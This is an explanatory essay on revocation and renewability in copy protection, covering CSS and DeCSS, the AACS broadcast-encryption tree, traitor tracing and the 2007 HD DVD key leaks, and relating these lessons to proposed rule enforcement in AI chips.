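# Key revocation and renewability in copy protection and trusted computing, and what they teach about rules enforced by AI chips

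## Why rules built into hardware need a way to be repaired

Digital rights management (DRM) limits what the owner of a device can do with protected content. Film studios, for example, rely on it to stop people copying their discs. Trusted computing is a related family of designs in which a processor shields a program and its data from everything else on the computer, and from the computer's owner. A hospital might rely on it to process patient records on a rented server. In both cases, someone wants a rule to hold on a machine that someone else possesses, so if the protection breaks after the machine is sold, the rule-maker cannot easily reach it to make repairs.

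Pay television faced this problem early. The French channel Canal+ launched in 1984 with a scrambled picture and a key that changed every month. Diehl (2007) recounts in *Content Protection* that schematics for pirate decoders soon appeared, and the key was so short that people could find each new one by trial and error. Changing the key therefore did little to repair the scheme, because each new key was just as short.

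### The secret sits inside the machine

Ordinary encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message sent between two people who trust each other, whereas copy protection has to guard a film against the person who receives it. *DVD Encryption Broken* (Schneier, 1999) explains why this is difficult. The player needs the key to decrypt the film and show it, so at some point both the key and the decrypted film are inside a machine that the viewer controls, and a skilled enough viewer can extract them.

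Schneier concluded that copy protection in software cannot work. He granted that secure hardware would make it work, but he thought tamperproof hardware was "largely a myth" and that someone would eventually defeat it.

Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003), in *Self-Protecting Digital Content*, also expected attackers to break some of the players in any popular format. But they drew a different conclusion, arguing that a protection scheme can survive breaks if its designers have planned what to do after one. Credit cards, for example, used magnetic stripes, which are fundamentally insecure, yet the card networks kept fraud below 0.1 per cent by detecting and responding to it. The paper is partly a sales pitch, because their firm, Cryptography Research, held patents on the remedy they recommended, but the argument about recovery doesn't depend on the firm's product.

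### Keys, signatures and attestation

A symmetric key is a secret number used both to encrypt data and to decrypt it. If a studio encrypts a film with such a key, every player needs that key to show the film, and anyone who extracts it from a player can decrypt the film.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private one that makes signatures and a public one that checks them. If a manufacturer signs each software update for its players, the players need only the public key, so someone who takes a player apart and extracts this key still can't forge an update. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party. A disc drive might present one, signed by the body that licenses the format, to prove to a player that the drive is a licensed model.

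The player has to check that certificate against something, and the chain of checks must end at a root of trust, which is the key or code that a device uses to check everything else and that nothing else checks. Coleman's *Digital Rights Management Systems and Key Revocation* gives the example of AACS, the protection scheme for Blu-ray discs, whose licensing body has its own "root" certificate built into every player and drive.

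In attestation, hardware signs a statement of what it is and what software it runs, and a remote party checks that statement. Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* describes the usual form, in which the chip computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the program in its protected area and signs it. The remote user compares the hash with the expected one, then checks the signing key against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. If either check fails, the user doesn't send the data.

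That protected area is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Costan and Devadas give the example of a cloud service for medical images. Users upload encrypted scans and send the decryption keys only to the program inside the TEE, so the company that runs the servers stores the scans but cannot view them. Intel's SGX is one such TEE.

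### Revocation and renewability

Revocation means excluding a particular device, key or software version from a system that keeps working for the rest. Renewability is the ability to restore a protection scheme's security after a break, whether by revocation, new keys, new code or new hardware. Revocation doesn't always restore security. If a pirate extracts the keys from a player and the studios revoke that player, the pirate can buy another of the same model and extract its keys the same way, so the scheme is no safer than before even though the revocation worked as designed. Renewal can also happen without revocation, as when a manufacturer fixes a flaw in every player before anyone exploits it.

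Kocher and colleagues set a demanding standard for renewability. A system must be able to restore security after attackers compromise individual devices and after they find flaws in a product's design, and this should not harm products without the flaw. Many schemes that could revoke a player met only the first requirement.

### Four repairs, from shallow to deep

The least invasive repair is to exclude a device. The rule-maker stops serving it, and nothing inside any machine changes. This helps only if the keys in the other devices are still secret. Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005), an assessment of AACS while it was still a draft, adds two practical conditions. Breaking a device has to be rare or expensive, or the attacker will replace each excluded player with a new one. The studios also have to be able to trace a pirated film back to the player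 that decrypted it, so they know which device to exclude. Even then, exclusion protects only future titles, because the excluded player can still decrypt discs released earlier.

The rule-maker's next option is to replace a secret by putting new keys into devices that people already own. The difficulty is delivering those keys securely. If a studio sends the new key encrypted under the old one, whoever stole the old key can read the new one too. The rule-maker therefore needs either a better-protected secret that the attacker has not obtained or a separate route into the device. Coleman explains that Microsoft had such a route for its Windows Media system. It could issue a new key and certificate to the company behind a player program, and that company could send its users an updated program. A player that sits under a television and has no internet connection has no comparable route. Replacement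 also fails if the leak is of a master secret that lets anybody compute every valid device key, since new keys computed from it are as exposed as the old ones.

Patching code is a more thorough repair, because it can remove the flaw that let the secret out. It depends on the root of trust and on the small piece of code that checks an update's signature. If the attacker controls those, the device may report a successful update that never took place. The device must also refuse rollback, a return to an older, vulnerable version of its code, and it must have been designed to accept patches. In 2018 NIST, the American standards institute, observed that firmware, the software stored permanently in hardware, often cannot be changed, so a device may be updated rarely or never in its lifetime.

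Repairs also depend on the device's owner, who usually decides whether to install a patch and is the person the rule restrains. To get around this, Kocher and colleagues proposed putting the security code on the disc. Each new film would carry its own program for the player to run, so a viewer who refused the new code could not watch the film. Independent Security Evaluators judged that such code could also patch a player's firmware or require extra checks from one suspect player model. They called its protection "time-limited" because attackers would eventually get through each version. Studios could tolerate this because piracy does most of its financial damage in the first few weeks after a release.

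The most thorough repair is to replace the hardware. This relies on almost nothing in the old device, which may be completely broken. It does require a corrected design, someone to pay for the exchange, and a way to make the old hardware useless so that people hand it in or throw it away. Pay television operators used a cheap version of this repair. From the late 1980s they put the secrets on a removable smart card, assuming that hackers would break the card rather than the scrambling method. When that happened, the operator mailed out new cards and customers kept their decoders. Diehl, who worked in the security laboratory of the electronics company Thomson, considered the approach a success. It worked because the designers had correctly guessed which part would fail and had made that part cheap to replace.

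### Class breaks

How much repair a scheme needs depends on how far one break spreads. A class break defeats every device of the same design. Schneier's essay *Class Breaks* (2017) compares mechanical door locks with the electronic locks used in hotels. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next one, even if it is the same model. A flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may let someone make a card that opens every room. If that person publishes the software, people with no skill can make the card too.

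If finding a way in costs F and applying it to each device costs c, an attacker pays F + cN to break N devices. If F is $1 million, c is $5,000 and the attacker wants 10,000 devices, the total is $51 million, nearly all of it for the repeated work. If the attack is a program that anyone can run, c is close to zero and the total stays near $1 million however many devices there are. A shared secret has the same effect as a shared flaw, because an attacker who extracts it from one device can give it to everyone.

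Real attacks often fall somewhere between these extremes, and where they fall can change over time. Independent Security Evaluators pointed out that the cost of repeating an attack may drop considerably once someone has worked out how to attack one player model. They also noted that revocation then works badly, because excluding players one at a time achieves little and excluding the whole model cuts off every honest customer who bought it.

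### CSS, the scheme that could not be repaired

DVDs went on sale in 1997 with a protection scheme called the Content Scramble System, or CSS. The disc's maker encrypted the film with a title key, encrypted the title key with a disc key, and stamped onto the disc 409 copies of the disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. A player used its player key to decrypt one of the copies, then used the disc key to decrypt the title key and the title key to decrypt the film. By 2000 more than five million American households owned a player, so players had to share the 409 keys. Every player of a given model carried the same keys.

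CSS had a form of revocation. Each disc held many copies of its disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. If a player key leaked, the studios could leave its copy off all new discs, and players that relied on that key could not play them.

In the autumn of 1999, Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two collaborators he knew only online took apart XingDVD, a software player whose maker had neglected to encrypt the player key. They used what they learned to write DeCSS, a small program that copied a film from a DVD to a hard disk with the protection removed. Johansen announced a version on 6 October, according to the *Informal DeCSS History Timeline*. CSS had hundreds of licensees, and carelessness by one of them was enough to defeat the protection. Kocher and colleagues were probably not surprised. Their firm had given up auditing CSS products because manufacturers wanted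 proof that theirs were not the "least secure" on the market and had little interest in fixing anything.

The planned response would have been to revoke the Xing key. That alone looks feasible, since Xing could have sent its users an updated program. But the group had used one working key to guess more than 170 others, as Patrizio (1999) reported in *Why the DVD Hack Was a Cinch*. The rest of the 409 keys were compromised later. Coleman concludes that the studios could have revoked every compromised key only by making all existing players useless for all new DVDs.

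Even a new set of 409 keys in new players would not have protected discs that used the same cipher. On 8 November, Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, showed that an ordinary PC could recover a disc key in less than 18 seconds without any player key. American export rules limited CSS keys to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities, but the cipher was so weak that Stevenson's attack took only on the order of 34 million steps.

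None of the other repairs was practical. Standalone DVD players had no general way to receive new keys, and their security code was fixed at the factory. Replacing the hardware would have meant replacing every DVD player in the world, and discs already sold could still have been copied. Kocher and colleagues thought CSS would probably have failed even with a sound cipher, because customers would not have accepted having a major manufacturer's keys revoked. Their guess about customers was never tested.

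The industry could still change the copy protection on products it had not yet sold. In December 1999 it was reported that DVD-Audio, a forthcoming music format, would be late while companies worked on a better system than CSS. Pioneer then announced that it would ship its players without the encryption and add it later through a firmware update. To protect films, the studios went to court. In January 2000 a judge in New York ordered the publishers of the hacker magazine *2600* to take DeCSS off their website. They removed it but linked to copies on other sites, and by July their list had grown to nearly five hundred sites.

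Diehl wrote in 2007 that there had been "no way to recover" and that the industry had learned to treat renewability and revocation as mandatory in any later scheme.

### The link to AI chips

Some researchers now propose that the chips used to train and run AI systems should themselves enforce limits on where they operate or what they compute. Rohlf (2024) called the idea "conceptually very similar" to DRM. As with DRM, the chip would check a signed licence before doing the work, while in the possession of the party it restrains. Rohlf expects this to make patching harder than for ordinary software, and wants the cost of any attack to rise at least in step with the number of chips, so that nobody can defeat them all with one program. One of the proposals he discusses, from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, reviews the track record of similar technology and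 includes a more encouraging case, the iPhone's Secure Enclave, which has largely held up in recent years. Rohlf replies that a government trying to get around export controls would spend far more on the problem than anyone has spent on unlocking iPhones.

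## Revocation: how AACS excludes one player among millions

The DVD's successors needed a scheme that would still work after a player's keys leaked. Eight companies, including Disney, Sony, IBM and Intel, developed the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which was used on Blu-ray discs and on HD DVD, a rival format that failed. AACS encrypts films with AES, a public and well-studied cipher, using 128-bit keys that are too long to find by trial and error. It usually gives each hardware player its own set of keys, whereas CSS gave the same keys to every player of a model.

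Excluding a single player is hard. A living-room player with no internet connection keeps the keys it was built with. The pressing plant makes identical discs without knowing who will buy them. The same disc therefore has to fail in the few players whose keys have leaked and work in every other licensed player, including models made years before it.

### One disc for every player but a few

Cryptographers call this problem broadcast encryption. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) described the method that AACS later adopted. A stateless receiver is a device that cannot record what it received in the past, so it can use only its factory keys and the current disc.

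Two obvious solutions require too much storage, either on the disc or in the player. The licensing body could give each player one key and encrypt the disc's key separately for every player in good standing. AACS has room for about 2.1 billion players, so those encrypted copies would fill 34 gigabytes, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc can hold. Alternatively, it could create a key for every possible group of players and encrypt the disc's key just once, for the group that excludes only the players whose keys have leaked. Each player would then have to store a key for every group it belongs to. With eight players, each would store 128 keys, and that number doubles with every player added.

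Naor and colleagues proposed a scheme in between, which defines a limited collection of groups of players in advance, each with its own key. To make a disc, the licensing body picks a few groups that together contain every player except the revoked ones, and encrypts the disc's key once with each group's key. The revoked players can't decrypt any of these copies, even if their owners pool their keys.

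An older system, used for DVD-Audio, had a similar structure but drew its keys from a grid. Each player held one key from every column, and revoking a player meant invalidating all its keys. Other players shared some of those keys, so a player that was never targeted could eventually lose all its keys and stop working. Naor and colleagues calculated that the DVD-Audio system could revoke about 10,000 players in the three megabytes set aside on the disc, and that their own method could revoke up to 250,000 in the same space.

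### From the disc to the film

In AACS the encrypted copies sit in a file on the disc called the Media Key Block. The body that licenses the system has published the details in AACS LA's *Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) and a companion volume, AACS LA's *Pre-recorded Video Book* (2019). A player gets from the Media Key Block to the picture in four steps:

1. The player searches the block for a group that includes it, and computes that group's processing key from the device keys it received at the factory.
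2. It uses the processing key to decrypt the media key. Every good player ends up with the same media key, even though different players get it through different groups.
3. It combines the media key with the Volume ID, a number that the plant records on the disc in a way that home recorders cannot copy. The result is the volume unique key.
4. It uses the volume unique key to decrypt the title key, and the title key to decrypt the film.

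The Volume ID is meant to stop simple copying. If someone copies all the ordinary data to a blank disc, the copy won't play because the player cannot complete the third step.

Revocation takes effect in the first two steps. The licensing body issues a new Media Key Block whose groups leave out the player whose keys leaked, and the plants put that block on new discs. When the revoked player reads one of these discs, it finds no group that includes it. AACS LA lets the manufacturer decide how the player responds, and suggests a diagnostic code for a service technician. Reprogramming the player to ignore the result doesn't help a pirate, because the player has no key that decrypts any of the block's copies of the Media Key. Independent Security Evaluators observed that the method therefore doesn't depend on the device following the rules.

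### Groups with a hole in them

Naor and colleagues define their groups with a tree. Each player is a leaf at the bottom, and each node above has two children. With eight players it looks like this:

```
              1
      2               3
  4       5       6       7
8   9   10  11  12  13  14  15
```

Suppose the keys of players 10 and 15 have leaked. In the simpler of the paper's two methods, called complete subtree, each group must consist of all the players under one node. Players 8 and 9 form the group under node 4, and players 12 and 13 form the group under node 6. Players 11 and 14 each need their own group, because the node above player 11 also covers player 10, and the node above player 14 also covers player 15. The disc therefore carries four copies of the media key, one each for nodes 4, 6, 11 and 14.

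AACS uses the subset-difference method, in which a group is all the players under node i except those under some lower node j. The group under node 2 except player 10 contains players 8, 9 and 11, and the group under node 3 except player 15 contains players 12, 13 and 14. Two copies of the media key now reach all six good players.

The number of copies never exceeds 2r − 1 for r revoked players, however many players exist. The paths from the top of the tree down to the revoked leaves split at no more than r − 1 places. Each stretch of path ends either at a split or at a revoked leaf, so there are at most (r − 1) + r = 2r − 1 stretches, and each needs at most one group.

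In the example above, the paths split at the top node, so no group is needed above the split. If players 8 and 10 had leaked instead, the disc would need the maximum of three groups: everyone under node 1 except those under node 2, then player 9, then player 11. If players 8 and 9 had leaked, the disc would need only one group, containing everyone except the players under node 4. Revoking neighbours together takes fewer groups, so if a manufacturer's players occupy one branch of the tree, the licensing body can exclude all of them with about as many groups as it would need to exclude one. For revoked players scattered at random, simulations by Naor and colleagues averaged about 1.25 copies per revoked player.

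### How a player can compute so many keys

Allowing holes saves space on the disc but creates many more groups, and each player belongs to a large share of them. Player 11 belongs to 17 groups in the small tree. In a tree with 4.2 million players, each player belongs to nearly 17 million groups. A cheap player can't store that many keys, so it stores a few and computes the rest.

The licensing body chooses a random value for each node that has players under it. It then works down from each of these nodes, such as node 2, using a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The function turns a node's value into a value for the left child, a value for the right child, and a processing key. Anyone who has the value at one node can compute all the values below it, but none above it. The processing key for "everyone under 2 except 10" is the one produced at node 10 when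 starting from node 2.

Each player receives the values for the nodes just off its own path. Player 8's path from node 2 runs through node 4, so it gets the values for nodes 5 and 9. From the value for node 5 it can compute the value for node 10, and from that the processing key. Player 11's path runs through node 5, so it gets the values for nodes 4 and 10 and can compute the processing key directly from the latter. Player 10 gets the values for nodes 4 and 11 and can't compute the value for node 10 from either. Player 15 isn't under node 2 and has no values from that series, so its keys would not help player 10's owner either.

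A player stores k values from a series that starts k levels above it. With N players the tree has log₂ N levels, so each player stores 1 + 2 + … + log₂ N values, plus one extra key for discs made before any player was revoked. The total is ½(log₂ N)² + ½ log₂ N + 1. AACS calls these stored values device keys.

| | Complete subtree | Subset difference |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on the disc in the example | 4 | 2 |
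| Most copies for r revoked players | r log₂(N/r) | 2r − 1 |
| Most copies for 1,000 revoked of 4.2 million | about 12,000 | 1,999 |
| Keys stored by a player, out of 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Keys stored by a player, out of 4.2 million | 23 | 254 |

A key is 16 bytes, so 254 keys take up about four kilobytes. The manufacturer pays for that memory once, but every disc has to carry the Media Key Block, which grows with each leak.

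### The tree that AACS uses

AACS LA gives each player a 31-bit number, which implies a tree with 31 levels and about 2.1 billion leaves. A full tree of that size would require 497 device keys per player, but AACS LA specifies only 253 and notes elsewhere that the keys for the largest subtrees do not exist.

The explanation appears in *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'* (2007), a mailing-list post by the cryptographer Hal Finney, copied on the Financial Cryptography blog. AACS applies the method only to the lowest 22 levels, which makes 512 separate trees with about 4.2 million leaves each. The 22 levels require 253 keys. The formula's extra key is unnecessary because the licensing body assigns one leaf in each tree to nobody and treats it as revoked from the start. Each tree in use needs at least one group of its own, but splitting the tree adds little data to the disc because Finney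 thought that only one tree was in use at the time.

Each copy of the media key takes 21 bytes, 16 for the encrypted key and 5 to identify the group. AACS LA puts the average at 1.28 copies per revoked player, close to the result of the 2001 simulations. Revoking 100,000 scattered players would add about 2.7 megabytes to a disc that holds 25 gigabytes, so disc space was unlikely to limit revocation.

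The licensing body, AACS LA, advertises "precise revocation without danger of collateral damage to innocent devices", and the mathematics supports this for hardware players with their own keys. But a leaf of the tree can represent more than one machine. Finney reported that all copies of a given software player were believed to share one set of keys. Revoking that set stops the program on each customer's computer until the customer installs an update with new keys. AACS LA expects out-of-date software players to be revoked fairly often, and asks manufacturers to make updating as seamless as possible.

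Hardware players are harder to update, so AACS tries to limit what a pirate can do with keys extracted from them. A typical living-room player recovers only a precursor of the media key from the Media Key Block and has to combine it with key conversion data from the disc. Ordinary computer drives do not read this data, so the extracted keys won't work directly in a pirate program on a PC, according to slides by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, for a December 2007 talk at the CCC's hackers' congress.

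### Revoking drives and programs

On a computer, the drive and the player program are separate products, often from different companies. The drive reads the disc, while the program holds the device keys and decrypts the film. Someone could write an unlicensed program that uses a leaked set of keys, so AACS also restricts which programs can obtain the Volume ID from the drive. Without the Volume ID, a program that has the media key still cannot compute the title key.

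The drive and the program each have a private key and a certificate signed by the licensing body. They exchange certificates and random numbers, and each checks the other's certificate. Each then signs the random number it received, which proves that it holds the private key and hasn't just copied someone else's certificate. The drive also checks the program against its list of revoked programs (AACS calls the program and its computer the "host"), and the program checks the drive against its list of revoked drives. If all the checks pass, they agree on a temporary key, and the drive sends the Volume ID with a code, computed from that key, which shows that nobody has altered the ID on the way. The first public draft of AACS, from April 2005, had only a one-way check. The licensing body added the two-way check and the list of revoked programs in February 2006.

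Old drives get new lists from discs. Every ordinary Media Key Block includes both lists and a version number. When someone inserts a disc, the drive compares the disc's version number with its stored list's. If the disc's list is newer, the drive checks the licensing body's signature and replaces the stored list before it ejects the disc. If the disc's list is older, the drive keeps the one it has, so inserting an old disc doesn't undo a revocation. Even a drive that has never been online therefore stops working with a revoked program once its owner inserts a new enough disc. HDCP, which protects the cable between the player and the television, also relies on revocation lists.

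This part of AACS therefore requires devices to store information, which the subset-difference method avoids. In return, it also affects old discs: once the drive has stored the new list, it refuses the revoked program's request for the Volume ID of any disc, including ones pressed years earlier. But a list has weaknesses that the tree does not. AACS LA requires a drive to store only the first 32 kilobytes of the list, enough for roughly 4,000 entries, although one entry can cover up to 65,536 consecutive identity numbers. A list also works only if the drive enforces it. According to the Financial Cryptography post, people had already obtained Volume IDs by altering drives' firmware and by eavesdropping on the cable between drive and computer.

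The licensing body later added bus encryption, in which the drive encrypts parts of the film again before sending them to the program. A drive with this feature won't authenticate any program that lacks it. Bus encryption doesn't protect discs pressed before the change, because they don't have the marks that show which parts to encrypt.

AACS can also revoke titles. If a pirate gets a valid certificate for an illegal pressing, the licensing body can add that certificate to another signed list. Players pick up this list from later discs and store it in at least 128 kilobytes of memory. Independent Security Evaluators warned that revoking a title also stops legitimate copies, and advised reserving this for extreme cases.

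### Finding the player that leaked

To revoke a player, the licensing body must know which one to revoke. If a pirate publishes a player's device keys, the licensing body can easily identify the player, because the keys correspond to a position in the tree. A processing key narrows down the source much less, since every player in the group can compute it. This was a particular problem for the first HD DVD discs, because no players had been revoked yet. The only hole in the tree was the reserved leaf, so a single processing key worked for every player. When someone published that key in 2007, the key itself did not identify the source.

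Finney suggested that, as a precaution, the licensing body could put each software player in a separate group. Each would then use a different processing key, so a leaked key would identify the player it came from. This would add a few copies to each disc. It would not work for hardware players, because there are far too many to give each its own group.

A pirate is even harder to trace if they publish only title keys or the decrypted film. To trace these leaks, AACS gives each player a second set of 256 keys, called sequence keys. The studio prepares several slightly different versions of short segments of a film and encrypts each version differently, so that players with different sequence keys decrypt different combinations of versions. The combination in a pirated copy then narrows down which player made it.

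Independent Security Evaluators doubted that the version proposed in 2005 would work. The licensing body would probably need four to six pirated films from the same player to identify it, and a pirate could buy a new player before then. A pirate who found the varied segments could also cut them out, losing perhaps 10 to 30 seconds of a feature film.

When pirates sell or share a cloned player, the licensing body can obtain the clone and test it. It gives the clone Media Key Blocks in which some of the copies are junk. If the clone stops playing, the group it was relying on must be among those with junk. The testers then split that group in two and test again, until they reach a single player. Jin and Lotspiech (2009), in *Unifying Broadcast Encryption and Traitor Tracing for Content Protection*, pointed out that this becomes slow when the clone contains keys from many players, because the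 number of tests grows with T³ log T, where T is the number of those players. With 100 sets of keys and a minute for each test, they estimated that tracing would take about 15 years.

Jin and Lotspiech's solution was a new kind of Media Key Block that gives different players different media keys, all of them valid for the disc. Each test then reveals more, because the testers can see which media key the clone obtained as well as whether it played. The number of tests grows only in proportion to T, and they say the testing takes hours. These figures are their own, and both worked at IBM, which had filed a patent on the idea. The same block also replaces the sequence keys for tracing pirated films. AACS adopted the new block, but older players cannot process it, so every pre-recorded disc has to carry both kinds.

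Revocation also depends on the licensing body keeping its own records secret. A leak of all the values it uses to compute device keys would expose even players not yet made. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's slides for the CCC congress listed a leak of the licensing body's secrets among the things that would break AACS forever, but described it as unlikely.

### The discs already on the shelf

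The licensing body can't change a disc after it is pressed. If a leaked processing key can decrypt a copy of the media key on the disc, anyone with the leaked processing key and the Volume ID can decrypt the film, whatever the licensing body puts on later discs. The first HD DVD discs all used the same processing key, so one leak exposed all of them.

New discs don't become safe immediately, either. Somebody has to notice the leak, work out its source and issue a new Media Key Block, and the pressing plants have to start using it. Finney thought the lead time for new discs could be many weeks or even months. Every disc pressed with the old block in the meantime can still be decrypted with the leaked key.

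The threat of revocation also depends on people wanting new films. If the owner of a revoked hardware player never buys another disc, they will not notice any change. Revocation therefore protects new releases, where piracy costs the studios most, better than it protects a back catalogue.

AACS has a partial remedy for titles that require an internet connection. If the Media Key Block on the disc is out of date, the studio's server can send a newer one, and the player must combine the media keys from both blocks to decrypt the title key. A revoked player can't obtain the second media key, so it can't decrypt the title key, even for an old disc. Films that play offline, including those on ordinary Blu-ray discs, don't have this protection.

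## The contest after a leak: what AACS revocation achieved

The designers of AACS expected some players to leak their keys. Their plan would work only if the licensing body could identify a leaking player, exclude it without harming other customers, and do both before attackers broke the next one. The first AACS-protected films went on sale in April 2006, and the first leak came eight months later.

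### The first leak and the first revocation

On 26 December 2006, someone using the name muslix64 posted a program on Doom9, a video forum. The program decrypted an HD DVD if the user supplied that film's key, and muslix64 reported finding such keys in a computer's memory while a software player was running. By mid-January, other members had found more keys while running WinDVD, Corel's software player, and a decrypted copy of the film *Serenity* was circulating on a file-sharing network.

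Halderman (2007) explained on the blog Freedom to Tinker that this was still a mild leak, because a title key opens only one film. Somebody has to extract the key from each new disc and put it online. A player's device keys, by contrast, open every disc that the player can play.

On 11 February the Doom9 member arnezami published the processing key that worked on every disc released by then. Halderman thought such a key would normally be worth little more than a title key. Felten pointed out that the licensing body could have used different processing keys on different discs, so that arnezami would have had to extract and publish many of them. On 24 February Slashdot's *AACS Device Key Found* (2007) reported that another member had found a device key, which came from WinDVD.

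The licensing body easily identified the source because, as Finney observed, the attackers had made little attempt to hide which programs they were using. Excluding those programs without harming customers was harder. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) quoted a *Los Angeles Times* reporter who called revocation "a blunt instrument". Revocation would affect everyone who used WinDVD or CyberLink's rival program, PowerDVD, including people who had never copied a film.

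AACS LA therefore had the software companies give their customers new keys before the new discs arrived. Corel released its update on 6 April. Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007) reported Corel's warning that anyone who skipped the update would no longer be able to play high-definition discs. On 16 April AACS LA announced that it had revoked the old keys of both WinDVD and PowerDVD. Discs mastered after 23 April would not play in either program without the update.

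Those discs reached the shops on 22 May, a hundred days after arnezami's post. Part of the delay was contractual because, according to Halderman's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), player manufacturers were entitled to ninety days' notice before a revocation. Felten's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) also gave a technical reason. If an update changed only the keys, attackers could repeat their earlier analysis and extract the new ones, so the manufacturers had to restructure their programs. Studios reportedly postponed some releases while they waited.

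Meanwhile, the licensing body tried to suppress the published key. From 17 April its lawyers told websites to remove it, citing the American law against tools for circumventing copy protection. On 1 May Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, began deleting posts about the key, and its users filled the site with the key until Digg gave up. By 4 May a Google search showed almost 700,000 pages containing the key, a figure quoted in Boing Boing's *AACS vows to fight people who publish the key* (2007).

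*Studios Face Tough Battle Protecting Hi-Def DVDs* (2007) reports that Michael Ayers, who chaired the AACS business group, said studios were already shipping new discs that the leaked key could not open. Customers who got those discs a few days early confirmed this, so the cryptographic revocation had worked as designed.

The new discs were protected for less than a week. On 17 May, five days before their official release, a company in Antigua called SlySoft updated its copying program, AnyDVD, to handle them. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the licensing body had revoked all the keys it knew of. On 23 May, the day after the release, an anonymous reader posted the new processing key in a comment on Freedom to Tinker, which let anyone decrypt the discs. A week later, arnezami confirmed that the key was genuine.

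### Publish the keys or keep them

An attacker who has broken a player doesn't have to publish its keys. Felten and Halderman's series covers the alternatives and how the licensing body could respond to each.

An attacker could instead run a decryption service. People would send in the header of a disc they own, which includes the Media Key Block, and the attacker would send back the title key. Halderman explained that the licensing body could pose as a customer and test the service with fake headers, much as it would test a cloned player. If the service used keys from one player, 22 answers would be enough to identify that player among 4.2 million. The attacker's best response is to serve only people they trust.

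Even if the licensing body finds the player, it may prefer not to revoke it. Halderman imagined an attacker who keeps the device keys secret and publishes a few title keys each week. Suppose 200 films are on sale, and the attacker has published title keys for 30 of them and adds two more every week. Once the licensing body revokes the player, the attacker has no reason to keep its device keys secret, and publishing them would let people decrypt the other 170 films at once. The licensing body must weigh those films against the two it loses each week. An attacker who understands this will publish title keys just slowly enough that revocation isn't worthwhile.

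One reader of the blog replied that studios earn most of a film's revenue in the first days and weeks, so they would give up the old films to protect the new ones. If so, the attacker's threat is weak. The events of 2007 didn't settle this, because arnezami had published a key that opened everything before AACS LA revoked anything.

### How much protection is left

Felten then modelled the whole contest. He measured success by how much more revenue studios would earn if AACS were unbreakable than if it had no effect. He noted that this amount could be negative. He and Halderman could not play their own HD DVDs on their computers because AACS did not accept the video cards, and ordinary customers with the same problem might stop buying discs. But a rational studio would leave AACS off its discs if it reduced revenue, so he assumed the amount was positive.

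The model has two parameters. L is the commercial lifetime of a disc, and the value of protecting the disc declines as e^(−t/L), where t is the time since release. C is the average number of days attackers need to break another player, and breaks occur at random. A broken player can destroy the remaining value of every disc already on sale. When attackers use it, they reveal which player they broke, and the licensing body then excludes that player from all later discs.

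The result is easiest to derive if attackers use each break immediately. The chance that a disc is still protected t days after its release is e^(−t/C), and the share of its value that falls on that day is (1/L)e^(−t/L). Multiplying the two and adding up over all days gives the share of the value that studios keep:

∫₀^∞ (1/L) e^(−t/L) e^(−t/C) dt = C / (C + L)

Felten found that attackers do somewhat better by waiting after each revocation until enough new discs have come out to be worth attacking. He still put the studios' share at approximately C/(C + L), where C is the time attackers need to break a player and L is a disc's lifetime. Studios keep 19 per cent if C is 21 days and L is 90 days, and 81 per cent if those figures are reversed. Felten had no good data, but he guessed that C would be weeks and L months. A reader thought L was much shorter, perhaps two or three weeks, because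 no film on the top-ten DVD sales chart at the time had been there longer than five weeks. If C and L are both 21 days, studios keep half.

This formula overstates the benefit to the studios, because Felten assumed that revocation protects new discs at once. Suppose instead that the licensing body needs 5 days to identify a leaked key and 90 more to get a new Media Key Block onto discs, and that attackers break the new block 21 days after that. The cycle lasts 116 days. Films released in the first 95 days have no protection even on their first day, and those released in the last 21 days lose it when the cycle ends.

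If I, D and N are those three periods and films are released at a steady rate, studios keep a fraction [N − L(1 − e^(−N/L))] / (I + D + N) of the value. The table gives this fraction for several cases.

| Days to identify the key (I) | Days until new discs (D) | Days until the next break (N) | Films protected on release | Value kept if L is 90 days | Value kept if L is 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
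| 5 | 90 | 21 | 18% | 2% | 7% |
| 5 | 21 | 21 | 45% | 5% | 16% |
| 5 | 90 | 180 | 65% | 37% | 58% |
| 5 | 90 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Halderman thought the licensing body might renegotiate the ninety days, but that pressing and shipping discs would always take at least several weeks. In the second row, even cutting the delay to three weeks doesn't help much if attackers are just as quick. Studios do far better when each new block holds for half a year, even if they still need ninety days to issue it.

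The last row describes an attacker with a spare key. SlySoft had one ready a few months after Felten told a reader that attackers would rarely have one, because they would need to break several players in an unusually short time. AnyDVD copied the new discs 41 days after Corel's update, using a key from another player, and outsiders couldn't tell how long SlySoft had had that key. In April Felten had guessed that attackers would extract keys from the updated programs within about three weeks.

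### Tracing leaks through the film itself

AACS had sequence keys to use against attackers who distribute only decrypted films. These keys give different players slightly different versions of short segments. Finney brought them up in response to Felten's model in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?* (2007).

In Felten's example, each segment has eight versions, so each segment in a pirated copy reduces the number of suspects by a factor of about eight. Eight segments could in theory identify one player among 4.2 million. In its slides for the CCC congress, the Electronic Frontier Foundation suggested that versions might differ by as little as a twinkle in a character's eye or a slightly changed camera angle. The patent application *Renewable traitor tracing* (Jin, Lotspiech and Nin, 2007) described how an extra block of data on each new disc could stop pirates reusing leaked sequence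 keys.

Attackers can respond by combining material from several players. According to the slides, a large enough group might produce a copy that implicated an innocent owner. Felten thought sequence keys made AACS more complicated without making it much more effective, because he had already assumed that the licensing body would always identify a player that attackers used heavily. Tracing can help make that assumption true, but it doesn't make the next player harder to break or get new discs into shops sooner.

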